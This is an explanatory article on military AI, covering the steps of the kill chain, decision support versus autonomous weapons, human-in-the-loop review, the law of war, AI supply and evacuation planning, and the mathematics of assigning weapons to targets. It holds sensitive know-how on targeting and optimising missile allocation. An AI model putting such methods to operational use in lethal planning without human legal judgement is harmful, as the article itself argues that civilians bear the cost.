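# AI in managing battlefield resources, and the case for restricting lethal military AI

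## What military AI systems decide, and what the law requires of the people who use them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast which units will run short of fuel, to plan the routes of supply convoys, to propose which aircraft should attack which target and, in some weapons, to find a target and strike it. Much of this work involves dividing limited battlefield resources, meaning ammunition, fuel, transport, medical care, sensors, aircraft and weapons, among units that all want more, while an enemy tries to destroy those resources. Some of these decisions kill people directly, and much of the public debate is about which decisions a commander may hand to a machine.

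### One strike, step by step

Soldiers call those steps the kill chain. The US Air Force's handbook on choosing and attacking targets, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, names six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (These come from the 2021 edition. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a revision that incorporates changes to the doctrine shared by all the US services.) Fixing a target means identifying it and working out exactly where it is. The "target" step covers choosing a weapon and getting approval to use it. Suppose an enemy truck carrying a rocket launcher drives out from under some trees to fire, and will be back under them in 15 minutes.

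In the find step, a drone's camera picks up the truck. The drone's crew were watching that road because commanders had told them what to look for. The Air Force discourages sending sensors out in the hope of seeing something. Image-recognition software can mark a shape in the video as a probable launcher, and an analyst accepts or rejects that recommendation.

To fix the launcher, the staff turn other sensors on it until they have identified it and located it accurately enough to aim. They may have to divert a second drone from its planned flight. That is a decision about scarce resources, and staff in the air operations centre can often make it without asking the air commander. Programs can merge a radar return with the video and estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed. The staff then track the launcher by keeping it continuously in view, which software can do by itself, following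 it from frame to frame. If the track breaks, the staff go back to fixing the launcher, or even to finding it.

The target step can take the longest. Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and look for a weapon that is in range, armed and available. Software can rank the options. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes AI tools that show an artillery staff officer the likely threats, the order in which to deal with them and the units best placed to do it. Someone with the authority to approve the strike then decides whether to do so. The Air Force regards targeting as a function of command, and it advises commanders to delegate that authority to whoever has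 the clearest understanding of the situation.

In the engage step, someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. Software can write and send that order. It can also carry out the strike, as when terminal guidance steers a missile or drone onto its target in the last part of the flight. In the assess step, crews then use their sensors to check whether the truck was destroyed, and the staff decide whether to attack again.

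Fifteen minutes is little time for all this. The Air Force expects that staffs may have to finish such an attack in minutes, and it advises them to work on several steps at once. It warns that faster decisions leave less time for coordination, with risks that include hitting friendly troops and civilians, breaking the law of war, and having two units use scarce weapons on the same target. A commander has to weigh these against the risk of letting the launcher escape. Much of the appeal of AI in the kill chain is that it saves some of that time, although a staff can use the time saved for more checking or for more attacks.

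### Supply systems, targeting support and autonomous weapons

The word AI covers programs used at very different points in this chain, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging them one at a time. Some help allocate supplies. Such a system might show a logistics planner which units will run out of ammunition first and suggest ways to resupply them. Others recommend targets, or weapons for targets. Both kinds are decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and recommends an action for a person to approve or reject. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that the output may be a description (a flagged vehicle in an image), a forecast of where enemy troops will move, or a proposed action. They single out targeting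 as the high-risk use.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its makers give it a target profile, such as a certain radar emission, and it strikes when its sensors detect a match. The person who switches it on may therefore not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, likewise defines them as weapons that select targets based on sensor readings rather than human input. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, but a drone that a pilot steers by radio is not one. The weapon does not have to contain AI, which participants in the United Nations talks on the subject have mostly treated as inessential to the definition.

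An error in an autonomous weapon causes harm more directly than the same error in a decision-support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, gives an example in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). A program searching for temporary command centres mistakes a peaceful gathering for enemy activity because its training data leave out local religious customs. An autonomous weapon that made this mistake would attack the gathering, whereas a decision-support system would display a false entry that causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

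In practice, the line between autonomous weapons and decision support is not always clear. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the phase in which forces carry out a mission, and decision support in several phases, from drawing up target lists onwards, but they add that the way a force deploys a system can blur the distinction. *Stop Saying “AI”* discusses another case, "last mile" targeting, in which a weapon has only limited autonomy or loses the connection to its operator on the way. A person may have picked the target, but software finishes the attack.

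### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by their place in a loop, the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike. Warrior Maven, a US defence news site, reports the definitions given by Eric Jensen, a former special counsel to the US defence department's chief lawyer. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot attack until somebody approves. With a person on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. A person out of the loop has no involvement after the machine is activated.

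The same weapon can operate under different degrees of human control. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems that entered service in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched that function on. The value of a supervisor on the loop depends on having time to notice a mistake and intervene, and against a fast missile there may be only seconds.

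The phrase "a human approves" can also cover very different amounts of review. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, an officer who receives forty recommendations from the launcher's software has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to watch the video, ask a lawyer about the farmhouse beside the trees and perhaps choose a smaller warhead. An officer who receives four hundred has seventy-two seconds for each, without a break, and can read the label, glance at a still picture and click. By the definition above, the officer is in the loop in both cases.

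Sources disagree on how closely real approvals resemble the hurried case. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, assumes a decision loop of under ninety seconds and an AI-written recommendation, and reports finding no published Australian doctrine on the standard for judging the commander who approves it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), an opinion piece on the US campaign against Iran, describes the idea that people have left the loop or approve strikes in seconds as a persistent misunderstanding. American commanders insist that AI supports the kill chain and does not control it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on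 what to shoot, and that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but they do not establish how long any particular officer looked at any particular target.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the worst case, Blanchard and Bruun write, the human becomes a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

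Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand, limit and answer for each use of force, not just press a button. The officer with seventy-two seconds and a still picture is in the loop but would most likely not meet that demand.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armies may fight, and it binds the people who use these systems, whichever kind they use. The most detailed rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it. A speaker from the Israeli military, giving a personal view at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), said it was widely accepted that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also requires certain precautions, though states disagree about their exact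 scope.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Under Article 52, an object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. A farmhouse qualifies only for some other reason, such as someone using it for the fight, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that nobody is. A program that recognises shapes can therefore classify the launcher much more easily than the farmhouse, whose status depends on what people are doing inside.

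Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no number for "excessive", so somebody has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which are different kinds of thing. The same harm to the family in the farmhouse may be excessive if the launcher has used up its rockets, but not if it is about to fire on a town.

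Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. The choice of weapon is therefore a legal matter as well as a technical one, and a program that ranks weapons only by speed and cost omits the civilian harm that planners must consider.

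Since these duties fall on people, a program's recommendation cannot discharge them. The Protocol also holds superiors responsible if they knew, or had information that should have told them, that a subordinate was going to break the law and did not do what they could to prevent it. A program is hardly a subordinate in that sense, and it is less clear how the rule applies to a commander who approves a bad recommendation in good faith. For Blanchard and Bruun, the difficulty with an autonomous weapon is whether the user could reasonably foresee and control its effects, while the difficulty with decision support is whether the user relied on the software for a legal judgement that was the user's to make.

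### The review of new weapons

Some legal duties apply before any attack. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts this duty among the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

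The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* sets out the steps of a review. Reviewers first ask whether any treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright. If none does, they ask whether its normal or expected use would comply with the general rules, for instance whether an army can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They need evidence of how the weapon performs, and they have to examine its expected use as well as its design, so a weapon might pass for use against warships on the open sea but fail for use in a city. If its makers modify the weapon after the review, Article 36 applies again. On that reading, a software update that changes how a weapon recognises targets should require a new review.

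The great majority of states have joined the Protocol, but the ICRC says in *Review of new weapons*, an undated page, that it knows of only a few with formal review procedures. Article 36 does not mention software. Whether a program that recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare is a matter of interpretation, and a program that schedules trucks seems to fall outside the article.

### A delivery of shells

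Yet a truck schedule can determine which units can fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and supports targeting. Artillery that receives targets this quickly also uses up its ammunition quickly. The two researchers therefore propose a decision-support system for resupplying artillery, which by their account does not yet exist.

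Suppose two batteries, one in the north and one in the south, each have twenty shells left, and a single convoy is carrying two hundred more. The program forecasts heavier fighting in the south, finds the southern road safer and recommends sending the whole load there. The planner reasonably agrees. That night the rocket launcher appears in the north, beyond the reach of the southern guns, and the northern commander has to decide whether to fire the last twenty shells at it. The supply decision made attacks in the north much harder and attacks in the south much easier, although nobody in the supply chain chose a target.

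The type of shell matters as much as the number. Suppose the convoy held the only guided shells, and the northern battery has unguided ones, which scatter more widely. The northern commander then cannot take the precaution of using a more accurate shell to protect the family in the farmhouse near the launcher. The commander can call for an aircraft, hold fire, or accept a greater risk to the family if the attack would still be proportionate. A planner who had no reason to consult a lawyer limited the commander's legal options hours before anyone saw the launcher.

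Supplies also influence targeting. The U.S. Air Force considers available fuel and munitions when choosing which aircraft or weapon to send, so a targeting program with access to the stock figures will tend to favour well-supplied units to carry out attacks. A supply program is still very different from an autonomous weapon, because people make many decisions between its advice and any attack. The importance of that advice depends on what the trucks carry and which unit goes without. The advice also depends on the stock figures, which according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are often kept in the slides and home-made spreadsheets of individual units.

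## Supply and transport: AI that forecasts needs and routes deliveries

The Marine Corps also has trouble with scattered stock figures. To find out whether a deployed unit has everything it needs, a Marine planner has to search several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records and build a spreadsheet, which can take several days, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, which supplies Marines across about 100 million square miles, is testing whether software can do this work in hours and then propose what to send where.

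The software is Manifest, which the American company Tagup sells as a "logistics decision engine". Marine medical logistics and an aviation unit, Marine Aircraft Group 39, already use it. In August 2026 Tagup announced a $2.1 million contract change that extends Manifest to supply planning for the whole Pacific theatre. The Marines are still only testing it at that level.

### From a stock count to a delivery

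If a Marine unit on a remote island has 60 fuel filters left for its trucks, Manifest needs that count and the locations of other filters. The program reads the Marines' inventories and service requests. Jon Garrity, Tagup's chief executive, told Defense One that the company had also loaded records of more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, so the program can look up who sells a part, where, and how long delivery takes.

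The program then forecasts how many filters the unit will use. The simplest method multiplies past use per truck by the number of trucks and the days ahead. Manifest works from individual repair records. According to Garrity, headquarters staff have generally left these records out of theatre plans. They might show that trucks on the island's dusty roads use up filters twice as fast as trucks in California.

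If a program forecasts that a unit will use five filters a day, a stock of 60 will last 12 days. If the next ship takes 15 days to arrive, the unit will spend three days without filters, and the program warns of a shortage. The warning would be more useful if it came while the unit still had more than 75 filters, a 15-day supply. Five a day is only a best guess, and at eight a day the filters would run out in the middle of the eighth day. A good forecast therefore gives a range, and the planner has to decide how much of it to cover.

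Next the program proposes deliveries. An aircraft could bring filters tomorrow if the crew leaves other cargo behind, a neighbouring unit could lend some, or the Marines could park a few trucks and wait for the ship. The Pacific command wants software that compares such options by their effect on readiness (how much of the equipment works), cost and operational risk. In July 2026 Tagup announced a contract for Manifest to make similar comparisons for the 1st Maintenance Battalion. When an engine or transmission fails, the battalion can repair it, send it to an outside provider or return it to a depot. Manifest uses past data to simulate each choice, predicts its time and price, and recommends one.

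Finally, a person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Manifest is a decision-support system, like the programs that recommend targets, but its planner usually has hours to think. The planner can also often correct a mistake with a later delivery, though blood or ammunition may then arrive too late.

### Savings that the seller reports

Tagup claims that Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 per cent and the materiel that Marines handle by 30 per cent, with no loss of readiness. An earlier Tagup announcement gave these figures as 20 and 40 per cent. The figures may cover different units or periods, and the company does not explain what comparisons they are based on. The command's spokesperson did not confirm them in the remarks that Defense One published. Even if the figures are right, they come from routine supply work, so they are weak evidence of how the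 program would perform after an enemy sank a supply ship.

Exercises would be a better test, but the results are missing. The US Army's command for Europe and Africa has chosen Gallatin AI's program Navigator for supply planning. Gallatin AI (2026) reports a year of trials at the Army's combat training centres, where units fight a mock enemy, but gives no figures on how accurate the forecasts were. Tagup's announcements contain no exercise results either. The Army also uses a program called Weapon System 360 to project how ready a unit's equipment will be. *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026), an article from the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, reports the Army's claim that the program turns weeks of manual work into minutes, but the Army gives no number for how often the projections came true. A fair test would have both the software and planners with spreadsheets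 forecast what units will use in an exercise, then compare the forecasts with what the units used.

Other American projects are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave two companies prototype contracts for a tool that forecasts supply needs weeks ahead (Jamison, 2026, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*). An officer in the 2nd Marine Logistics Group is developing a program to help commanders see whether their units can support an operation and, if not, why (DVIDS, *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG*). Air Force teams have used the Maven Smart System to build prototypes that recommend airlift routes and cargo priorities (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon*).

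### The agency that orders the parts

A forecast for the island helps only if somebody has bought enough filters. The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the armed forces' global supply chain, does much of that buying. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in October 2026 that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver (MeriTalk, 2026). The agency therefore has to predict shortages of those parts years ahead.

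It is easy to overstate how much of this work AI does. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already run autonomously at the agency. Agentic AI usually means software that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The agency has itself counted nearly 200 programs that use robotic process automation, a simpler technology that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries, and estimates that they save 300,000 working hours a year. Both counts may refer to the same programs.

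*Bot Boost* (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026) describes bots that notify suppliers, write reports and retrieve proofs of delivery. One team of employees built bots for 20 such uses, which processed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, according to the agency. The bots do useful clerical work, but they don't decide which unit gets scarce supplies.

The Defense Logistics Agency lets software handle many purchases. Its CIO, Roberts, cited about 10,000 automated contract orders a day in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025), and he wanted people to have to fix fewer of them. The agency also had more than 55 AI models "in various stages of production, testing and use", some of them for forecasting demand. That total includes models still being tested, so it doesn't show how many the staff rely on.

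Roberts was more cautious in February 2026, saying that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that the goal was AI that helps people decide without deciding for them (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). A month later, he still spoke of the "digital employee" as something to come (Defense Logistics Agency, 2026, *A conversation with the chief information officer*). The agency had set a target of 85 per cent accuracy for its planned support by September 2026 (DVIDS, 2026, *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration*). In October, the officials MeriTalk quoted were still preparing the data for AI, and the report gave no figure for the target.

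### Sharing out a thousand shells

Forecasts will be wrong, and the harm an error does depends partly on how the planner divides the stock. In a larger version of the earlier problem of the two batteries, a depot holds 1,000 shells, and the program forecasts that the southern unit will need 800 and the northern unit 600. The forecasts total 1,400, which is 400 more than the depot holds. Sharing in proportion to the forecasts gives the south 571 shells and the north 429, about 71 per cent of each unit's forecast need.

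Then the enemy attacks in the north, so the southern unit needs only 500 shells and the northern unit needs 900. The forecast was right about total demand but wrong about how it would be split between the units, which leaves the south with 71 shells to spare and the north 471 short.

Suppose the planner had kept 200 shells at the depot and split the other 800 in the same proportion, 457 to the south and 343 to the north. Once the attack began, the planner could have sent those 200 north.

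| What happens | South has | North has | South is short | North is short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner sends all 1,000 at once | 571 | 429 | 0 | 471 | 471 |
| The planner holds back 200, and they reach the north | 457 | 543 | 43 | 357 | 400 |
| The planner holds back 200, and they never arrive | 457 | 343 | 43 | 557 | 600 |

With the reserve, the total shortfall is 400 shells. No plan can do better, because the two units need 400 more shells than exist. The reserve works because every shell ends up with a unit that can fire it.

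The reserve also has to arrive. If *p* is the chance that the 200 shells get through, the expected shortfall with a reserve is 400*p* + 600(1 − *p*), or 600 − 200*p*. That is smaller than 471 only if *p* is above roughly 0.64. If the forecast had been right, the reserve would not have helped even on a safe road, because sending everything at once would also have left the units 400 short. So a planner should hold back more when the forecast is doubtful and less when the road is dangerous. In a war both are likely to be true at once, and the planner needs an estimate of each to decide which should count for more.

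### Routes under attack

Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the depots, routes and networks that supply them. Garvey, Lwin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* that the United States cannot assume safe access to its depots and supply lines in a Pacific war. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, thinks the Pentagon has made the problem worse by relying on regular processes and precisely timed deliveries. These cut waste, but an enemy can study them, and AI makes that easier. In September 2026 he called instead for "randomized push logistics", as Lawrence (2026) reports in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*. In push logistics, headquarters sends supplies without waiting for a unit to ask, which helps when the unit cannot call. Randomising deliveries prevents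 the enemy from working out the route in advance.

Varying routes makes convoys harder to ambush but lengthens the average journey. Suppose two roads lead to a unit, one taking four hours and the other six. A program that minimises travel time always picks the four-hour road, and an enemy with one ambush team soon learns where to wait. If the planner tosses a coin for each convoy, the team will meet only half of them on whichever road it watches, but the average journey grows to five hours. Sending three-quarters of the convoys by the short road cuts the average to four and a half hours, but a team on that road then meets three-quarters of them. Software becomes useful when the planner must choose among dozens of roads, ports and airfields and check each one for bridges, fuel and timing. The commander still decides how much extra travel time to accept for safety.

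Reed was describing what AI could do. He said his command was currently working on a secure and authoritative body of data, which such routing would need first.

The Army's supply command in the Pacific already uses AI for the narrower purpose of deciding what to store far forward. *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (Defense One, 2026) reports that its commander, Major General Gavin Gardner, said in June 2026 that AI helps his staff to analyse demand and make these choices, because they cannot store everything there. The command also uses uncrewed boats, so if a missile hits one, the Army loses the cargo but no sailors. Larger ones, more than 100 feet long and able to carry four to eight shipping containers, are in trials. Gardner would eventually like between 30 and 100 medium-sized vessels across the region, but one obstacle is American maritime law, which requires a minimum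 crew.

### China's bet on civilian networks

China's Joint Logistic Support Force, set up in 2016, coordinates supply for all the country's military services. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, describes its use of AI in Homeland Security News Wire's *China's Military AI Logistics*. A network of sensors monitors fuel stocks and distribution in real time. In exercises in plateau, border and coastal regions, Chinese forces have tested sensors that feed programs for predicting needs and scheduling deliveries, along with cargo drones and uncrewed tracked vehicles that carry supplies. The military hopes to shorten the time between a unit's request and the delivery, but Mako reports no measurements of whether the exercises did so.

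The larger difference from American plans is who owns the lorries and the data. The Chinese military has signed agreements with large logistics and e-commerce companies, so its planners can treat national freight networks as an extension of their own, with far more transport and data in peacetime than they would have alone. American planners put more weight on dispersed stocks, hardened military communications and independence from commercial networks near the front, and often accept higher peacetime costs for it. Mako leaves open whether the Chinese arrangement would keep working under attack. An enemy who disabled a freight company's network could also disrupt the army that depends on it, although a large civilian fleet gives planners many ways round a single broken link.

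### When the data fail

A forecast built on peacetime records can be badly wrong in the first week of a war, because combat burns trucks as well as wearing out their brakes. Wartime records show what units used, not what they needed. If a battery received 50 shells and fired them all, the records show 50, even if it could have used 300. A program that learns from those records will keep sending it too few. Reed said his command's difficulties included scarce data and flawed synthetic data, meaning artificial records that developers generate where real ones are missing. A program trained on synthetic data will learn any wrong guesses its developers made about how a war would go.

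When communications break down, the program works from old figures. Suppose a battery reports 200 shells at noon, loses its radio link and fires 150 by evening. The depot's screen still shows 200, and the program sends the evening convoy elsewhere. Staff can guard against this if the screen shows the age of every figure and the program assumes that a silent unit keeps firing at the forecast rate. They can also arrange deliveries in advance that go ahead without a request. Roberts also warned that adversaries can attack connectivity to disable AI tools.

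Manipulation is worse, because nothing looks broken. Reed warned that enemies might tamper with algorithms and lead planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". An intruder who changed the southern unit's recorded stock from 500 shells to 50 could draw the next convoy south while the attack came in the north. False reports of a blocked bridge could push every convoy onto the one road where an ambush is waiting. Randomised routing would not help, because there would be no other road to choose.

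Human approval gives little protection if the planner sees the same false figures as the program. The company Scale AI is to supply software that Army logisticians can use to check Navigator's recommended plans, but it too may miss a bad plan if it reads the same corrupted stock record. Someone has to check the stock independently, for example by radioing the unit's supply sergeant or counting the crates.

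### Who goes short

There is still a good case for using these programs. Planners now spend days copying figures between databases, which doesn't require a human, and a unit may run out of supplies while it waits for a plan. Better forecasts also mean fewer trips with unused cargo, so fewer drivers have to travel dangerous roads. Garrity makes a related point about ships, where unneeded spares take up space.

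A program that minimises idle stock would treat the 200 shells at the depot as waste, along with the filters that a unit keeps in case the ship is late. A 30 per cent cut in materiel is a saving if the Marines had too much, but a danger if it cuts into the reserve for a war. The result depends on how heavily the program weighs cost against the risk of running out. A supply officer can read and dispute these settings only if the seller makes them visible.

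The same is true of priorities between units. In the shell example, sending 800 shells south and 200 north would also have left a total forecast shortfall of 400, as would sending 400 south and 600 north, or any other split that gave neither unit more than its forecast need. The total shortfall therefore can't show which plan is best, even though the plans give the northern unit very different numbers of shells. Proportional sharing is also a priority rule, and a poor one if the northern unit is holding the only bridge. Ukraine uses another rule for part of its drone supply, giving units points, which they can exchange for equipment, for confirmed hits. Any such rule reflects a view about what the fighting is for, so the commander should choose it.

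Masha Danilova of the Defense Innovation Unit said, in Jamison's report, that the Pentagon's planned forecasting tool was meant to "substantially reduce the amount of time logisticians spend managing conflicting logistics priorities". Finding a second ship so that both units get what they need is pure gain, but settling the conflict with a weight that a contractor chose amounts to a command decision that no commander reviewed. Lieutenant General Mark Simerly, the director of the Defense Logistics Agency (2026), made a similar distinction in May, saying that AI would do the analysis while employees applied judgement and made the decisions.

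### Evacuating the wounded

Medical evacuation, like other transport problems, has more requests than vehicles, but wounded people who have to wait may die. Gallatin's contract in Europe covers medical supplies and planning for casualty evacuation. This planning means estimating how many ambulances, beds and units of blood an operation will need, and a program that does it better than a spreadsheet will save lives. The company does not claim that Navigator performs triage, which is sorting the wounded by how urgently they need care and how much it would help them.

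Suppose a program decides where to send a helicopter that can make only one flight before dark. Four wounded soldiers in a valley each have a 70 per cent chance of surviving if they wait until morning and a 90 per cent chance if they fly now. Two soldiers on a ridge each have a 20 per cent chance if they wait and a 50 per cent chance if they fly now. Flying to the valley saves 0.8 lives on average (four times 0.2), and flying to the ridge saves 0.6 (two times 0.3). A program set to save the most lives sends the helicopter to the valley, while one set to help the worst wounded first sends it to the ridge. Both rules have defenders among doctors, and making the program more accurate would not settle which rule to adopt.

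Errors in the survival estimates could also change the answer. If the soldiers on the ridge had a 65 per cent chance of surviving after a flight, going there would save 0.9 lives and the answer would reverse. Estimates drawn from civilian hospitals could easily be off by that much for blast wounds treated late, and a medic who can see the patients may have information that the program lacks.

Article 10 of Additional Protocol I forbids distinctions among the wounded on "any grounds other than medical ones", and it protects the enemy's wounded as well. A program that flew pilots out first because they are hard to replace would break that rule. A program could also break it without anyone writing such a preference into the code. If past crews had collected officers sooner than privates, a program that learned from their flight records could do the same, and a doctor who saw only its final ranking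 would have no easy way to notice.

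## Matching weapons to targets: the US Air Force battle-management experiments

Missiles are scarce too, and software can allocate them among targets much as it allocates shells among batteries. Mathematicians call this weapon-target assignment, the problem of distributing limited weapons among targets for the best total effect. Air-defence systems such as Patriot have to solve it within seconds, and the Maven Smart System also recommends weapons to its users. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments to test whether AI can help its staff match weapons to targets.

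### The assignment problem

In the standard version, the planner chooses how many weapons to fire at each target so as to make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here *i* is a type of weapon and *j* is a target. Vⱼ is the value of target *j*, which somebody sets according to how much the commander wants to destroy it. The chance that one weapon of type *i* destroys target *j* is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons that the planner fires at it. So 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon fails, and raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that all of them fail. Multiplying these chances across the weapon types (Πᵢ) gives the chance that the target survives the attack. Multiplying that by Vⱼ gives the target's expected remaining value, and adding these values over all targets (Σⱼ) gives the total. For each type *i*, the xᵢⱼ must be whole numbers that add up to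 no more than the weapons available.

Suppose a planner has three identical missiles, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. A rocket launcher is worth 10 and a fuel truck is worth 4.

| Missiles at launcher | Missiles at truck | Launcher value left | Truck value left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.3² = 0.90 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.20 | 2.10 |
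| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.00 | 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 | 3.36 |

Two at the launcher and one at the truck is the best plan. (Firing all three at the truck would leave more than 10.)

The formula assumes that each missile succeeds or fails independently of the others. If an enemy jammer makes either all the missiles miss or none, the second missile at the launcher adds nothing, and the best plan leaves 4.2, twice as much as the table shows. The formula also assumes that the crew fire everything at once. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on a new method for the problem, distinguishes this static version from dynamic ones, which update the pairings between rounds of firing. If the crew can see the result of each shot before firing again, they should shoot at the launcher until it is destroyed, then at the truck. That leaves about 1.13 on average, but checking each result takes time, during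 which the launcher may escape.

### Putting a number on civilian harm

Suppose the truck is parked in a village. The planner can add a penalty, C, to every plan that fires at the truck, to represent the expected harm to the villagers. The two-and-one plan then scores 2.10 + C, while firing all three missiles at the launcher still scores 4.27. The program switches to firing all three at the launcher once C exceeds 2.17, so it recommends firing a missile into the village if the planner enters 2.1 but not if the planner enters 2.2. Nobody can estimate harm to the villagers that precisely, or say with confidence how to convert it into units in which a rocket launcher is worth 10.

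The switching point also depends on the other numbers. If an officer raises the truck's value from 4 to 8 for purely military reasons, the switching point rises from 2.17 to 4.97. The program will then allow more than twice as much civilian harm, even though nobody has reconsidered how much harm to the villagers should count.

A safer design leaves the truck off the list until a person has judged that attacking it would be lawful, and lets the program assign missiles only to permitted targets. That person can judge proportionality from the facts of the case, without a conversion rate fixed in advance. The approval has to cover the weapon and the time as well as the target, because the program could otherwise change the harm the person agreed to by choosing a larger missile or moving the attack to market day.

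With the truck left out, firing the third missile at the launcher reduces the value left by only 0.63. The program will fire it anyway because the formula assigns no value to unused missiles, though a commander who expects another launcher tomorrow might prefer to keep it.

### How software produces a plan

A planner with three missiles can check every plan by hand. If each of 20 different weapons is assigned to one of 10 targets, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. *Distributed Marginal Return* cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

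Exact methods guarantee the best plan without checking every plan. *A Decomposition Approach to Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control*, which is about assigning vehicles to attackers, describes a common exact method called branch and bound. The program first builds a complete plan with a quick rule and scores it, with lower scores being better. It then takes a group of plans that share their first few decisions and calculates a score that no plan in the group can beat. If that score is worse than the score of the plan it already has, the program discards the whole group. In the missile example, once the program has found the plan that leaves 2.10, it can discard every plan that fires only one missile at the launcher, because the launcher alone would leave 3.00. *Distributed Marginal Return* associates exact methods with small or simplified cases. They now seem able to handle larger ones, since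 *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) cites work that solves large cases in seconds with a refined version of branch and bound.

Heuristics are faster rules that usually give a good plan but don't guarantee the best one. A greedy rule assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it does the most good at that moment. This works with identical missiles: the first goes to the launcher, the second to the truck and the third to the launcher. With different kinds of weapons it can fail badly. Suppose two targets are each worth 10. Missile A has a 0.9 chance of destroying the first target and 0.8 of destroying the second, while missile B has a 0.8 chance against the first and only 0.1 against the second. The greedy rule assigns A to the first target and then B to the second, which leaves an expected 10 of the original 20 in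 target value, while swapping the two missiles would leave 4.

Other heuristics start from complete plans and improve them. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites several, including genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good plans and keep the best results, and tabu search, which changes a plan step by step without undoing recent changes.

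With machine learning, most of the computation happens before the battle. In reinforcement learning, a neural network assigns weapons in many simulated battles, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. The trained network can then propose a plan almost instantly. Its plans may be poor if the real battle differs from the simulated ones, and there is no guarantee of how close they are to the best possible plan.

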